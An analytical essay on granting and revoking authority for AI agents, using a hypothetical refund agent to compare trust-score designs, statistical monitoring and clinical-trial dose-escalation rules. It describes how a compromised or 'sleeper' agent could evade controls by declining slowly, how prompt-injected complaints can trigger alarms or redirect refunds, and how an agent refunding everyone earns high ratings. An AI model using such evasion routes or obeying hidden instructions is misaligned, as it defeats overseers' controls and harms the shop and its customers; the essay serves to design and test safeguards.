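The clerk can avoid this problem by betting against the claim that the agent's failure rate is 1% or more, starting with $1. Every clean refund increases the stake by about 0.5%, and every wrongful one halves it. These odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1%, and unfavourable to the clerk if it is higher. The stake reaches $20 after 595 clean refunds in a row, and each wrongful refund adds about 138 to the number of clean refunds needed. The clerk can check the stake at any time and never has to restart the count. However, even a perfect agent has to issue about twice as many refunds.

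*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses a similar bet to certify groups of agents. Unlike the 3/n rule, its test doesn't assume independent outcomes, because the bet is against a claim about the chance of success at each step given everything that came before. But winning the bet shows only that the agent was reliable enough at some point, and it may have become less reliable since.

### Less proof to restrict than to promote

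None of these methods determines how large the error budget should be, and it needn't be the same in both directions. Under the FDA's draft, stopping a trial for harm usually requires less proof than stopping it for benefit. Waiting for certainty about harm means injuring more patients, while a false claim of benefit can put a useless drug into general use.

The protocol of a trial of antimalarial and antiviral drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, sets different boundaries for evidence of harm and evidence of benefit. At interim analyses about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trial, the z-score must reach 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 to cross the harm boundary, and 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 to cross the benefit boundary. The investigators chose a Pocock-type boundary for harm because they weren't trying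 to prove harm definitively. At the first analysis, results would cross the harm boundary by chance alone in about one in 110 trials, and the benefit boundary in about one in 130,000.

The heart drug trial CAST shows what can happen without a boundary for harm. Its investigators were confident enough in the drugs to propose testing only for benefit. The monitoring board added a boundary for harm that was as strict as the one for benefit, but it wasn't yet in force when the board saw its first results in September 1988. One group had 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 571 patients, and the other had three among 576. According to the University of Washington slides, the z-score of −3.43 would have crossed the planned boundary of −3.22. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and decided not to stop the trial whichever group it was. By April 1989 the count was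 35 to 13 across all three drugs, and the result crossed the boundary. When the trial continued with moricizine alone, the board allowed a 5% error for harm and 2.5% for benefit.

For the refund agent, the equivalent is to let weaker evidence lower its level than raise it. The cost is more mistaken restrictions. Suppose the clerk reviews refunds in batches of 40, that a good agent gets 2% wrong and that a bad one gets 10% wrong:

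| Lower the level if a batch contains | Chance of restricting a good agent | Chance of catching a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more wrongful refunds | 0.8% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 78% |
| 2 or more | 19% | 92% |

The most sensitive rule catches 92% of bad agents in their first batch. It would also almost certainly restrict a good agent at least once in 1,000 refunds, because 1,000 refunds contain 25 batches. Even the least sensitive rule would have about a 19% chance of doing so. At 60 refunds an hour, the agent reaches 1,000 in less than a day, so a sensitive rule is practical only if a mistaken restriction is mild and the shop can correct it quickly.

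The FDA's draft also describes cases that need more proof of harm. If a drug seems to be working, a committee may need a precise measure of a side effect before it can weigh that harm against the benefit. Similarly, if the refund agent gets money to thousands of customers within minutes, the shop may want a second batch before it makes them all wait. It could pause only the largest refunds while it collects that evidence.

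## Rules that turn evidence into a level of authority

Counting wrongful refunds in batches of 40 resolves only one question about one kind of evidence. The shop may also have complaints, drift alerts and records of blocked requests, and a program that restricts the agent automatically needs an exact rule for combining them. Several designs from 2026 combine the evidence into a score and assign permissions to each range of scores. Their behaviour depends on choices that look minor, such as how fast the score recovers, or whether the rule reacts to any low score or only to a falling one.

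### How false alarms wear down a trust score

*AGENTCAP*, the permission system that isolates an agent after three anomalies in a row, keeps a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1. Each outcome produces a new score:

$$t' = \begin{cases} t + r(1-t) & \text{after a normal outcome} \\ t(1-d) & \text{after an anomaly} \end{cases}$$

By default, $r = 0.01$ and $d = 0.3$, so a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly cuts the score by 30%. One anomaly lowers an agent's score from its starting value of 0.8 to 0.56, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.44. The agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8 ($0.44 \times 0.99^{79} \approx 0.199$).

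Now suppose that a share $q$ of all outcomes is anomalous. The average score $m$ settles where the expected gain from normal outcomes equals the expected loss from anomalies:

$$(1-q)\,r\,(1-m) = q\,d\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{(1-q)r}{(1-q)r + qd}$$

| Share of outcomes flagged as anomalous | Long-run average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 2% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.39 |

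A sample banking policy in *AGENTCAP* requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. The refund monitor discussed earlier flagged 1% of good refunds. If every flag counted as an anomaly, the score of an agent that never made a mistake would average 0.77 and be below 0.8 slightly more than half the time. False alarms alone can therefore restrict a good agent. To keep the average at 0.8, the monitor could flag no more than about one outcome in 120.

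In practice the good agent would probably do worse than that, because the system also counts its own refusals as anomalies. Say one false alarm takes the agent from 0.8 to 0.56. When the agent next tries to pay a valid refund, the system refuses because 0.56 is below 0.8, and the refusal lowers the score to 0.39. The agent tries again, the system refuses again, and the score falls to 0.27, which is below the 0.3 threshold where the sample policy revokes everything and isolates the agent. An isolated agent can't regain authority, since the system refuses all its requests. The software could prevent this by telling the agent to stop asking or by leaving this kind of refusal out of the score.

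A faster recovery rate would help. With $r$ at 0.05, an agent with 1% of its outcomes flagged averages 0.94 and one with 5% flagged averages 0.76, so the 0.8 threshold falls between them. At the default rate, both average below 0.8. The right rate depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms, which the shop has to measure first.

*AGENTCAP* tests 23 settings of the score's parameters. The system isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies and approved the one legitimate request in each trial. This is reassuring about how it responds to repeated anomalies, but a single request can't show how an honest agent fares over thousands of outcomes. The system's benchmark results don't show this either. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero in one benchmark and from 12% to zero in another, but it also checks every request directly, for instance to see whether a payment's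 recipient came from untrusted text, and none of the experiments measures the score's contribution separately.

### Quick to restrict, slow to promote

The six-level simulation by Shihab and colleagues tests a rule called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. TRAP combines trust $T$, stability $S$ and contextual risk $R$, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score.

$$g = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,S - 0.2\,R$$

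Readiness maps onto the levels like this:

| Level | Readiness that maps to it | Readiness needed to rise to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 and above | – |

An agent begins at the level its first readiness score maps to. After that, TRAP checks three cases in order at each observation:

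1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous observation, the agent drops at once to the level that its new readiness maps to, unless it is already at or below that level.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level, the observation counts towards promotion. After three such observations in a row the agent rises by one level, and the count starts again.
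3. In every other case the agent keeps its level, and the count returns to zero.

Suppose the refund agent has trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20. Its readiness is 0.535, so it holds level 3 and can issue refunds of up to $50 on its own. Then it starts refunding goods that nobody returned. Trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70, which gives a readiness of 0.24. Readiness has dropped by 0.295 between two observations, and TRAP cuts the agent to level 1, where it can only read orders.

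If the same fall happens in five equal steps of 0.059, readiness goes from 0.535 to 0.476, 0.417, 0.358, 0.299 and finally 0.24. No single step exceeds 0.10, so TRAP does not lower the agent. The agent ends in the same poor condition but still pays refunds by itself. TRAP never lowers an agent whose readiness falls slowly enough, even if it falls to the bottom of the scale.

No agent can be promoted to level 5, the top of the scale. Promotion requires a readiness of 0.85, but a perfect agent in a situation with no risk has a readiness of only 0.80. In the simulation, risk never fell below 0.15, so even a perfect agent's readiness was at most 0.77.

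### What the simulation found

Shihab and colleagues generated 100 traces without involving an actual agent. Each trace is a made-up history of trust, stability and risk over 100 intervals. The signals are steady for 40 intervals, poor for 20, and then gradually recover. At interval 40, trust drops by 0.20 to 0.40 and stability by 0.10 to 0.25, while risk jumps from at most 0.30 to at least 0.60.

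The comparison covers TRAP and four other rules, all run on the same traces. A static rule never changes the starting level, so it represents fixed approval. One rule applies TRAP's logic to trust alone, and another applies it to risk alone. A symmetric rule uses the full readiness score but requires three consecutive observations to lower the level as well as to raise it.

| Rule | Intervals until the first cut | Intervals from the start of recovery to the first promotion | Share of promotions made while the agent was doing badly |
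|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never | Never | – |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 1% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 24% |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.1 | 0% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 0% |

TRAP restricted the agent in the same interval as the sudden decline. The symmetric rule took two intervals longer because it required three observations. The risk-only rule recovered fastest but made about a quarter of its promotions during the bad period. The simulator draws a new risk value at every interval, so a few low draws in a row can look like an improvement.

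TRAP promoted agents sooner on average than the symmetric rule, even though both require the same evidence before a promotion. Of the 99 traces on which both rules promoted the agent, TRAP did so earlier on 34 and at the same time on 65. A likely explanation is that recovery time counts only the first promotion. An agent that TRAP has cut to level 1 needs a readiness of 0.40 to move up, while one that the symmetric rule has left at level 2 needs 0.55. If so, TRAP's recovery is faster partly because some agents start from a lower level, where the first promotion requires less readiness.

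TRAP promoted sooner than the symmetric rule, so a larger share of its promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60 (55.5%, compared with 48.0%).

The more revealing experiment came later. Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals and counted the intervals of excess authority, in which an agent's level was higher than its readiness supported. The bad period lasts 20 intervals, so 20 is the worst possible result:

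| Rule | Sudden decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

TRAP left the agent with too much authority for less than one interval on average when the decline was sudden, and for between 15.9 and 18.9 intervals when it was gradual. For the two slowest declines, TRAP did slightly worse than never changing the level, because it had promoted a few agents before the decline began and never demoted them. The figures fall from left to right only because readiness takes longer to drop below the agent's level when the decline is slower. Shihab and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they report that the prediction failed.

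This matters because an agent could realistically fail through slow decline. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that recommends settings for mobile phone antennas. After a faulty update, its recommendations begin to drift from the approved values. Each day's readings might look much like those from the day before.

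### Adding a second trigger

Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a rule with two triggers. It would keep the immediate cut after a sharp drop, and it would also lower an agent's level when its readiness is too low for that level.

Suppose the second trigger copies the symmetric rule and lowers the refund agent by one level after three observations in a row that are more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current level. For level 3, that means below 0.45. In the five-step decline, the second, third and fourth readings (0.417, 0.358 and 0.299) are all below 0.45, so the agent drops to level 2 at the fourth. If readiness then stays at 0.24, the agent drops to level 1, the level its readiness supports, at the seventh observation, two observations after the decline ends. Without the second trigger, it would never reach level 1. The drawback is that noisy readings could restrict a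 good agent in a second way.

Other designs already react to sustained poor performance. Sharma and colleagues prove that their rule keeps reducing trust in a tool for as long as the tool violates policies or harms the network. They also limit how many intermediate states the tool can pass through before it loses all access. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that demotes network-repair agents for a category of incident if their failure rate in that category is too high over a set period. Such a rule applies however quickly performance declines, although a long period would delay the response.

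### Why identical agents can hold different levels

TRAP's third case, in which an agent keeps its level, also means that two agents with the same readings can have different levels. Suppose engineers fix the fault in the refund agent after its cut from level 3 to level 1. Its trust, stability and risk return to exactly what they were, with a readiness of 0.535. The agent rises to level 2 after three observations and then stops, because level 3 requires 0.55. A twin that never had the fault has the same readiness but is still at level 3. The twin pays refunds of up to $50, while the repaired agent only drafts them, and this difference lasts as long as their readings stay the same.

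Shihab and colleagues summarise an earlier study that measured this effect by constructing many histories that ended in the same condition. In all 50 conditions tested, the highest and lowest final levels were three apart. In one example, two agents both end with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16, but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3.

Some of those gaps would close over time, however. Readiness in that example is 0.536. Under the published rule, an agent at level 0 whose readiness stayed at that value would climb to level 2 within six observations, leaving only the one-level gap between levels 2 and 3. A wider gap can last when readiness is lower. The agent that slid slowly to 0.24 stays at level 3 indefinitely, while a new agent that starts at 0.24 gets level 1 and stays there.

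It makes sense for the level to depend partly on history. Otherwise, an agent whose readiness hovered around 0.50 would gain and lose the right to pay refunds several times a day. An agent that collapsed last month may also deserve more caution than one that never has. But TRAP uses history badly. It is stricter with an agent that failed suddenly and recovered than with one that is failing slowly now, and the clerk can't tell from the level alone which of the two is running. The clerk should record the readiness score beside the level. Shihab and colleagues also suggest letting an inherited level fade when conditions have been stable for a while, another idea they haven't tested yet.

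### Making the weakest layer count

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) recalculates every permission at every step instead of carrying over earlier levels. An agent's past still affects its scores, but two agents with the same scores, weights and thresholds always get the same permissions.

Their design is for groups of agents that work together, and the threat is a "sleeper" that behaves well until it has earned dangerous permissions. They divide trust into five layers: epistemic (whether the agent's claims are reliable), behavioural, role, social and institutional. Each layer has its own checks. A layer's trust $T$ comes from two running totals, $a$ for passed checks and $b$ for failed ones:

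$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{pass}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + \omega\,[\text{fail}], \qquad T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The brackets equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The factor $\gamma$, 0.985 in their simulation, makes old evidence fade, and $\omega$ makes each failure count as much as three passes. If the agent passes a share $\rho$ of its checks, trust settles at

$$T^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \omega(1-\rho)}$$

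With $\omega = 3$, an agent that passes 90% of its checks gets a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% gets 0.125. The long-run average in *AGENTCAP* has the same form, with $\rho = 1 - q$ and $\omega = d/r = 30$. Each failure therefore weighs ten times as much, and an agent with 10% of its outcomes flagged averages 0.23 instead of 0.75.

The important difference from TRAP is in how the layers combine. Suppose the refund agent stays polite, keeps to its role and follows procedure, but begins to invent facts about orders with complete confidence. Four layers stay at 0.75 and the epistemic layer settles at 0.125. A plain average is still 0.625, which would pass the simulation's threshold of 0.55. Nipu and colleagues use a power mean, which gives low values far more influence:

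$$\Phi = \left(\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, \tilde{T}_\ell^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = -6$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of layer $\ell$, and $\tilde{T}_\ell$ is its trust after a discount for weakness in the layers it depends on. With equal weights, the combined score is about 0.16 even without the discount, so the agent loses the permission however well it behaves otherwise.

The simulation followed one agent over 400 runs. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of the checks in every layer. Then its epistemic reliability fell to 30% while its behaviour stayed good. The system revoked a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average, with a median of 2. A rule based on behaviour alone would never have revoked it. The simulated trust scores matched the formula for $T^*$ to within 0.007 on average.

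The speed is less impressive than it looks, because with these settings three failed checks in a row lower a layer's score from 0.75 to only about 0.67. The combined score must usually have been close to 0.55 before anything went wrong, or it would not have crossed that threshold so soon. Chance alone moves the score of a 90% reliable layer by about 0.05 in either direction, so an honest agent would probably sometimes lose the permission too. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so nobody can tell whether the rule distinguishes sleepers from honest agents or just revokes permissions readily. A shop would also need a check that detects invented facts, which the simulation assumes is available.

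### Judging a score by itself

TRAP did very well and then very badly on excess authority, which compares an agent's level of authority with its readiness. TRAP also uses readiness to set that level, so if the readiness score is wrong, both the rule and the test of the rule are wrong in the same way.

If the shop estimates trust from customers' ratings, an agent that refunds everybody gets excellent ratings, as in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. With trust of 0.9, stability of 0.9 and risk of 0.2, its readiness is 0.68, which maps to level 4. Its measured excess authority is zero, even though it gives up to $500 at a time to people with no valid claim.

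The amount of excess authority attributed to the trust-only rule depends heavily on the score used to measure it. After a sudden decline, Shihab and colleagues found 17.2 intervals of excess authority when they measured the rule against the combined readiness score, but 1.65 when they measured it against trust, the signal it follows. The rule's decisions were identical in both cases. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't an independent safety outcome. Their comparison between sudden and gradual decline still holds, because it concerns how TRAP follows its own score. The simulation can't show whether following that score would prevent any harm.

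An independent yardstick has to come from outside the score. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) uses the share of an agent's outputs that a person had to correct. For a batch $W$ of outputs, with $c(x) = 1$ if output $x$ needed a correction and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

Staff corrected ten of the refund agent's 300 drafts at level 2, a rate of 3.3%. If bored staff missed errors, the rate would look better than it should, but at least it doesn't depend on the agent's own score. Similarly, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* uses patterns in human overrides of an agent's decisions to trigger a review.

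These rules are easier to test on robots, because anyone can measure where an arm ends up. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a system with five "gears" that limit an agent's individual actions and four governance states above them. Ramaswamy and Wang simulated 10,000 episodes in a cell of three assembly robots, with faults whose size came from a US government dataset on the accuracy of real robot arms. Their system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a baseline that controlled a single agent. That baseline was easy to beat, and the detection rate doesn't show whether the system chose the right level of authority after finding a fault, but the faults did not come from the system's own scores.

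For the refund agent, the shop could replay a year of old claims after its accountants have determined which were valid. It could add up the wrongful refunds that each rule would have let through and the valid ones that it would have delayed. The shop could then compare TRAP with a crude rule such as "drop to level 2 after more than three wrongful refunds in 40", a comparison that none of these papers makes.

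### Where the weights come from

TRAP's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and its level boundaries are design choices that nobody has fitted to data. Shihab and colleagues tried three other sets of weights, and the average time to the first promotion ranged from 10.0 to 12.6 intervals. The choice of weights can also change the level an agent qualifies for. An agent with trust, stability and risk all at 0.9 has a readiness of 0.54 with the standard weights and would start at level 3. With another of the tested sets (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3), its readiness is 0.36 and it would start at level 2.

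Varying the size of the drop that triggers an immediate cut between 0.05 and 0.15 didn't change the results for restriction or recovery, because the simulated collapses were so large that every setting caught them. The test therefore doesn't help a real shop choose a setting.

Adding up signals creates a deeper problem, because a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. An agent with trust and stability scores of 0.95 still has a readiness of 0.56 at the maximum risk of 1, which is enough to hold level 3 and pay refunds by itself. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the shop means by "risk", but with a weighted sum, the shop accepts it without anyone discussing it.

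Microsoft's AgentMesh, a toolkit that gives AI agents identities and trust scores from 0 to 1,000, shows how arbitrary such sums can be. Its *Trust Score Calibration Guide* weights policy compliance at 35%, successful tasks and normal behaviour at 25% each, and valid credentials at 15%. *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the same toolkit, instead weights policy compliance and security at 25% each, output quality at 20%, and efficient use of computing and good relations with other agents at 15% each. Under the specification, an agent can make up for losing 60% of its security score by going from the worst possible efficiency to the best.

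The two documents also differ on how idle agents lose points. In the guide, an agent's score doesn't decay during its first week without activity. In the specification, an agent loses two points by default for every hour without a positive signal, or 336 points in a week. Under those defaults, an agent at 700, in the "trusted" tier, would return from a week's shutdown at 364, in the "probationary" tier. The guide's sample calculation also gives a total of 750, but its own formula gives about 773 for the same components. Both totals fall in the same tier, but a 23-point difference near a boundary would change what an agent may do.

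The guide is more transparent about thresholds. It offers three sets, from conservative to permissive, and an agent needs a score of 700, 600 or 400 to send email, depending on the set. An organisation has to decide how much risk it accepts, and having to choose a set at least makes that decision visible.

Nipu and colleagues adjust the weights when harm occurs. Someone or something identifies the layer that caused the harm, and that layer's weight grows. In their simulation, the weights shifted towards the epistemic layer after the collapse, as intended. But identifying the cause may be no easier than guessing the right weights. If the shop blames a bad refund on the agent's manners when the cause was an invented fact, the wrong layer's weight will grow.

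Demotion by category, as in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, avoids much of the weighting. It needs only a failure rate and a limit for each kind of work. The shop could stop the agent from paying claims about missing parcels but let it keep paying claims about broken goods. Rare categories would have too little evidence to judge, and the shop would still have to choose the limits. But a clerk can explain "six of the last 50 parcel refunds were wrongful" to the head of customer service more easily than a readiness of 0.417.

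### Outsiders who provoke alarms

Customers can set off alarms on purpose to exploit any rule that automatically tightens an agent's permissions, but the score in *AGENTCAP* is particularly vulnerable because refused requests lower it. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to refund someone else's order. If the agent requests the payment, the system refuses it and no money leaves the shop, but the agent's score falls from 0.8 to 0.56. Two more such messages isolate the agent, which shuts down the refund service and makes every other customer wait.

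*AGENTCAP* counts refusals against an agent because one that keeps probing for gaps in its permissions should lose trust. An agent that obeys hidden instructions is also partly at fault, but the score doesn't distinguish a bad agent from a decent one under attack. The system does record which check each request failed, and the shop could use that record. When the recipient of a payment came only from a customer's message, the shop could block that customer and either leave the agent's score alone or lower it by less. A compromised agent might then hide its probing behind customers' messages, so the shop would still want to count those refusals somewhere. No test of the system has yet included attackers who adapt to it.

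TRAP is open to a different version of this attack. Suppose the refund agent is at its usual readiness of 0.535 and somebody floods the shop with suspicious claims, which raises risk from 0.20 to 0.75. Readiness drops by 0.11 to 0.425, and TRAP cuts the agent from level 3 to level 2. The next day the flood is over and readiness returns to 0.535, but regaining level 3 requires 0.55, which this agent doesn't normally reach. It therefore stays at level 2 until it performs better than usual or a person intervenes. An attacker who controlled the agent would instead want it to keep its level, and could let its behaviour worsen slowly enough to avoid the trigger.

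Under Microsoft's specification, one agent's failure also lowers the scores of the agents it has dealt with, and of those that they have dealt with in turn. By default, the direct neighbours receive at most 30% of the penalty, and the effect halves with each further step. This makes sense if a compromised agent may have passed on bad data, but it also allows an attack. Someone with a disposable agent in the network could have it deal with the refund agent a hundred times, which brings the link between them to full strength, and then make it fail on purpose to lower the refund agent's score. Sharma and colleagues also weaken the effect at each step, and they prove that such a cascade always ends, but the proof doesn't establish that the neighbours' scores should have been lowered at all.

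A human review can undo a restriction that an attacker provoked, if it happens soon enough. Under Microsoft's guide, an agent whose score falls below 500 can only read data, its owner receives an alert, and a manual review must take place within 24 hours. Staff at the refund shop could still have to handle every refund for up to a day. The attacker can send the same three messages again the next morning, so the reviewer has to deal with their source as well as restore the agent's level.

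## Giving an agent more authority

Restoring a level the refund agent has held before is easier to justify than granting it a new one. Suppose the agent has issued 3,000 refunds at level 3, where the limit is $50, and accountants have found no mistakes in them. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on such refunds is probably below 0.1%. The shop now wants to move it to level 4, where the limit is $500. None of the 3,000 refunds was for more than $50, so the record contains no direct evidence about how the agent will handle larger ones.

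An agent could fail more often on larger refund claims even if its competence stayed the same, because these claims are often different in kind. The agent can settle a $30 claim for a shirt that didn't fit by looking up the order, but a $400 claim for a laptop with a cracked screen may require working out who cracked it. Mistakes on larger claims also cost more, and fraud is more likely. Forging a receipt takes about as much work for $40 as for $400, so a fraudster who ignored the shop before may start trying different stories on the agent once it can approve larger refunds.

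A new permission can also create risks in combination with old ones. Zhang and Zhang warn that two tools that each look low-risk can together let an agent leak data if one of them can send information over the network. An agent with more authority also often works longer between checks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that if each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, only about 36% of 20-step tasks succeed ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Someone who checked each step separately would see only the 95% success rate.

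Companies routinely promote employees on similar evidence. Shajari argues that this works better for people than for agents because an employee with a higher spending limit still has a job and a reputation to lose, can face prosecution, and may hold back from a permitted payment that looks wrong. An organisation can't assume that an agent will hold back in the same way.

### Trying out a higher level

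The shop can start with a trial that affects nobody, in which staff keep handling claims between $50 and $500 and the agent records what it would have paid. After 1,000 claims, the shop compares the agent's answers with the staff's. This shows whether the agent judges expensive claims as staff do, although someone has to decide who was right when they disagree. The trial can't test how the conversations would have gone if the agent had asked the questions. It also won't attract fraudsters, because they have nothing to gain by fooling an agent that doesn't pay out.

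Next, the shop can let the agent decide 5% of these claims itself. If there are 200 a day, the agent handles ten, and it takes a month to reach 300. A program should pick the claims at random, because staff might hand over the easy ones. Random selection also allows a fair comparison with the claims that staff handle. But this trial still understates fraud. Suppose a forged receipt would fool the agent but not the staff. It has a one in 20 chance of reaching the agent, so a false $400 claim is worth $20 on average to the person who makes it. That rises to $400 once the agent handles every claim.

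A cap on total exposure limits the damage if these trials have missed something, including failures nobody has thought of. At level 4 and 60 refunds an hour, the agent could pay out $30,000 an hour. The shop could cap unverified refunds at $5,000 in total, but this would also slow down learning. If verification takes a month and refunds average $250, the agent can issue only 20 a month, so 300 refunds would take more than a year.

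The shop can also make the grant temporary, so that level 4 lapses after 60 days unless the clerk renews it. Zhang and Zhang warn that authority keeps increasing unless something reduces it over time. An expiry date forces someone to review the evidence, though it doesn't produce any. The period has to be longer than it takes to discover harm. If customers' banks usually report disputed payments after 45 days, a 30-day grant will come up for renewal before the first reports arrive.

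After the promotion, staff can review every refund above $300 and one in ten of the rest. This finds problems in the least familiar cases, but the clerk should calculate error rates separately for the two groups, since large refunds are overrepresented in the sample. Reviewers also have to keep up with the agent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes how an agent can stay within its permissions while producing more work than its policy assumed people would have to review. If the agent goes from 60 refunds an hour to 200, a one-in-ten sample grows from six an hour to 20, which is too many for one person at five minutes each.

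*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a commercial version of gradual promotion. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, whatever its test results, and can only read and list data. To rise, it must keep its score above a threshold for a rolling window of 50 actions. It drops immediately if its safety score falls below a floor. The system also slips test cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's live work.

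AWS reports no results from using this design, and 50 actions is a small sample. An agent with 50 clean actions could still fail about 6% of the time. Counting actions also doesn't account for how long harm takes to appear, and the refund agent would get through 50 refunds in under an hour. To rely on a rule like this, the shop would need to add a minimum period, such as 60 days.

### How cancer trials raise a dose

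Early trials of cancer drugs have a formal procedure for a similar problem. Nobody knows the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and safety at a low dose doesn't prove safety at the next one. Researchers therefore start low and raise the dose in steps, watching for dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects serious enough to disrupt normal activities and require treatment.

The best-known procedure is the 3+3 rule. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a course held in Brussels in 1972. A common version works like this:

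1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, move to the next dose and start again with three new patients.
3. If one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up only if none of the new patients has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, stop. The dose below is usually declared the maximum tolerated dose.

The rule is popular partly because doctors can apply it without a statistician. Jaki and colleagues cite a review that found it in 96.7% of early cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, report a share of about 74% for 2020 to 2022. Its use may now be declining, since Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, cite 40% for industry protocols from 2021 to 2024.

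The rule makes large decisions on very little evidence. If a dose causes severe toxicity in a share $p$ of patients, the chance that the trial moves up to the next dose is

$$(1-p)^3\left[1 + 3p(1-p)^2\right]$$

| True rate of severe toxicity | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Under the rule, a dose that seriously harms half of all patients has about a one in six chance of passing. The rule can also stop a trial too early. A trial of six doses that each harm only 10% of patients has about a 45% chance of stopping before all six pass.

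One problem is that the rule ignores results from other doses. If one of three patients has a severe toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%, and the rule uses no other data to narrow it. Jaki and colleagues report that 35% of patients in 3+3 trials receive the best dose, compared with 55% under designs that use all the data. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 real trials. On average, nine patients per trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 rule, and four under a version of the continual reassessment method. But only six of the trials used that method, and they tested different drugs.

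The continual reassessment method estimates the risk at every dose from all the results so far. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine* describes its use for a leukaemia drug. The investigators chose five doses and a target risk of 33%, and guessed the risk at each dose before treating anyone. The first three patients received the lowest dose. After each group of three, they updated all five estimates and gave the next group the dose with an estimated risk close to 33%.

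Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, list several models that can link the doses. In the simplest, the estimated risk $r_i$ at dose $i$ is the initial guess $p_i$ raised to a power that is the same for every dose:

$$r_i = p_i^{\,a}$$

The power $a$ starts at about 1. Severe toxicities push it down, which raises every estimate, and patients without them push it up. The table applies two invented values of $a$ to the leukaemia trial's guesses:

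| Daily dose (mg per m² of body surface) | Initial guess | Bad early results ($a = 0.5$) | Good early results ($a = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 39% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 57% | 19% |
| 6 | 50% | 71% | 35% |

The next group would get 1 mg after bad results and 6 mg after good ones. Some researchers also forbid skipping untested doses, so good results at 0.5 mg lead only to 1 mg.

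How well continual reassessment works depends on the initial guesses, especially when there are few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 45.7% of the time on average, and continual reassessment found it between 36.1% and 49.3% of the time, depending on the guesses and the size of the groups. The refund agent has only three levels at which it pays refunds on its own, so a more sophisticated rule might not help the shop much.

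### What the shop can copy

The shop could raise the refund limit in steps sized like the dose increases in cancer trials, which are traditionally 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40%, and 33% each time after that. The limit would go from $50 to $100, $167, $250, $350, and $466 before it reached $500. Each step would expose the shop to a smaller range of unfamiliar claims than a single tenfold increase from $50 to $500.

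The numbers of patients used in trials don't carry over to an agent's refunds. According to Wheeler and colleagues, trials often accept a 20% to 35% risk of severe toxicity, and the patients usually have advanced cancer that other treatments have failed to control. A shop can't accept an agent that gets a quarter of its refunds wrong. Three correct refunds would be very weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since one that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of getting three right.

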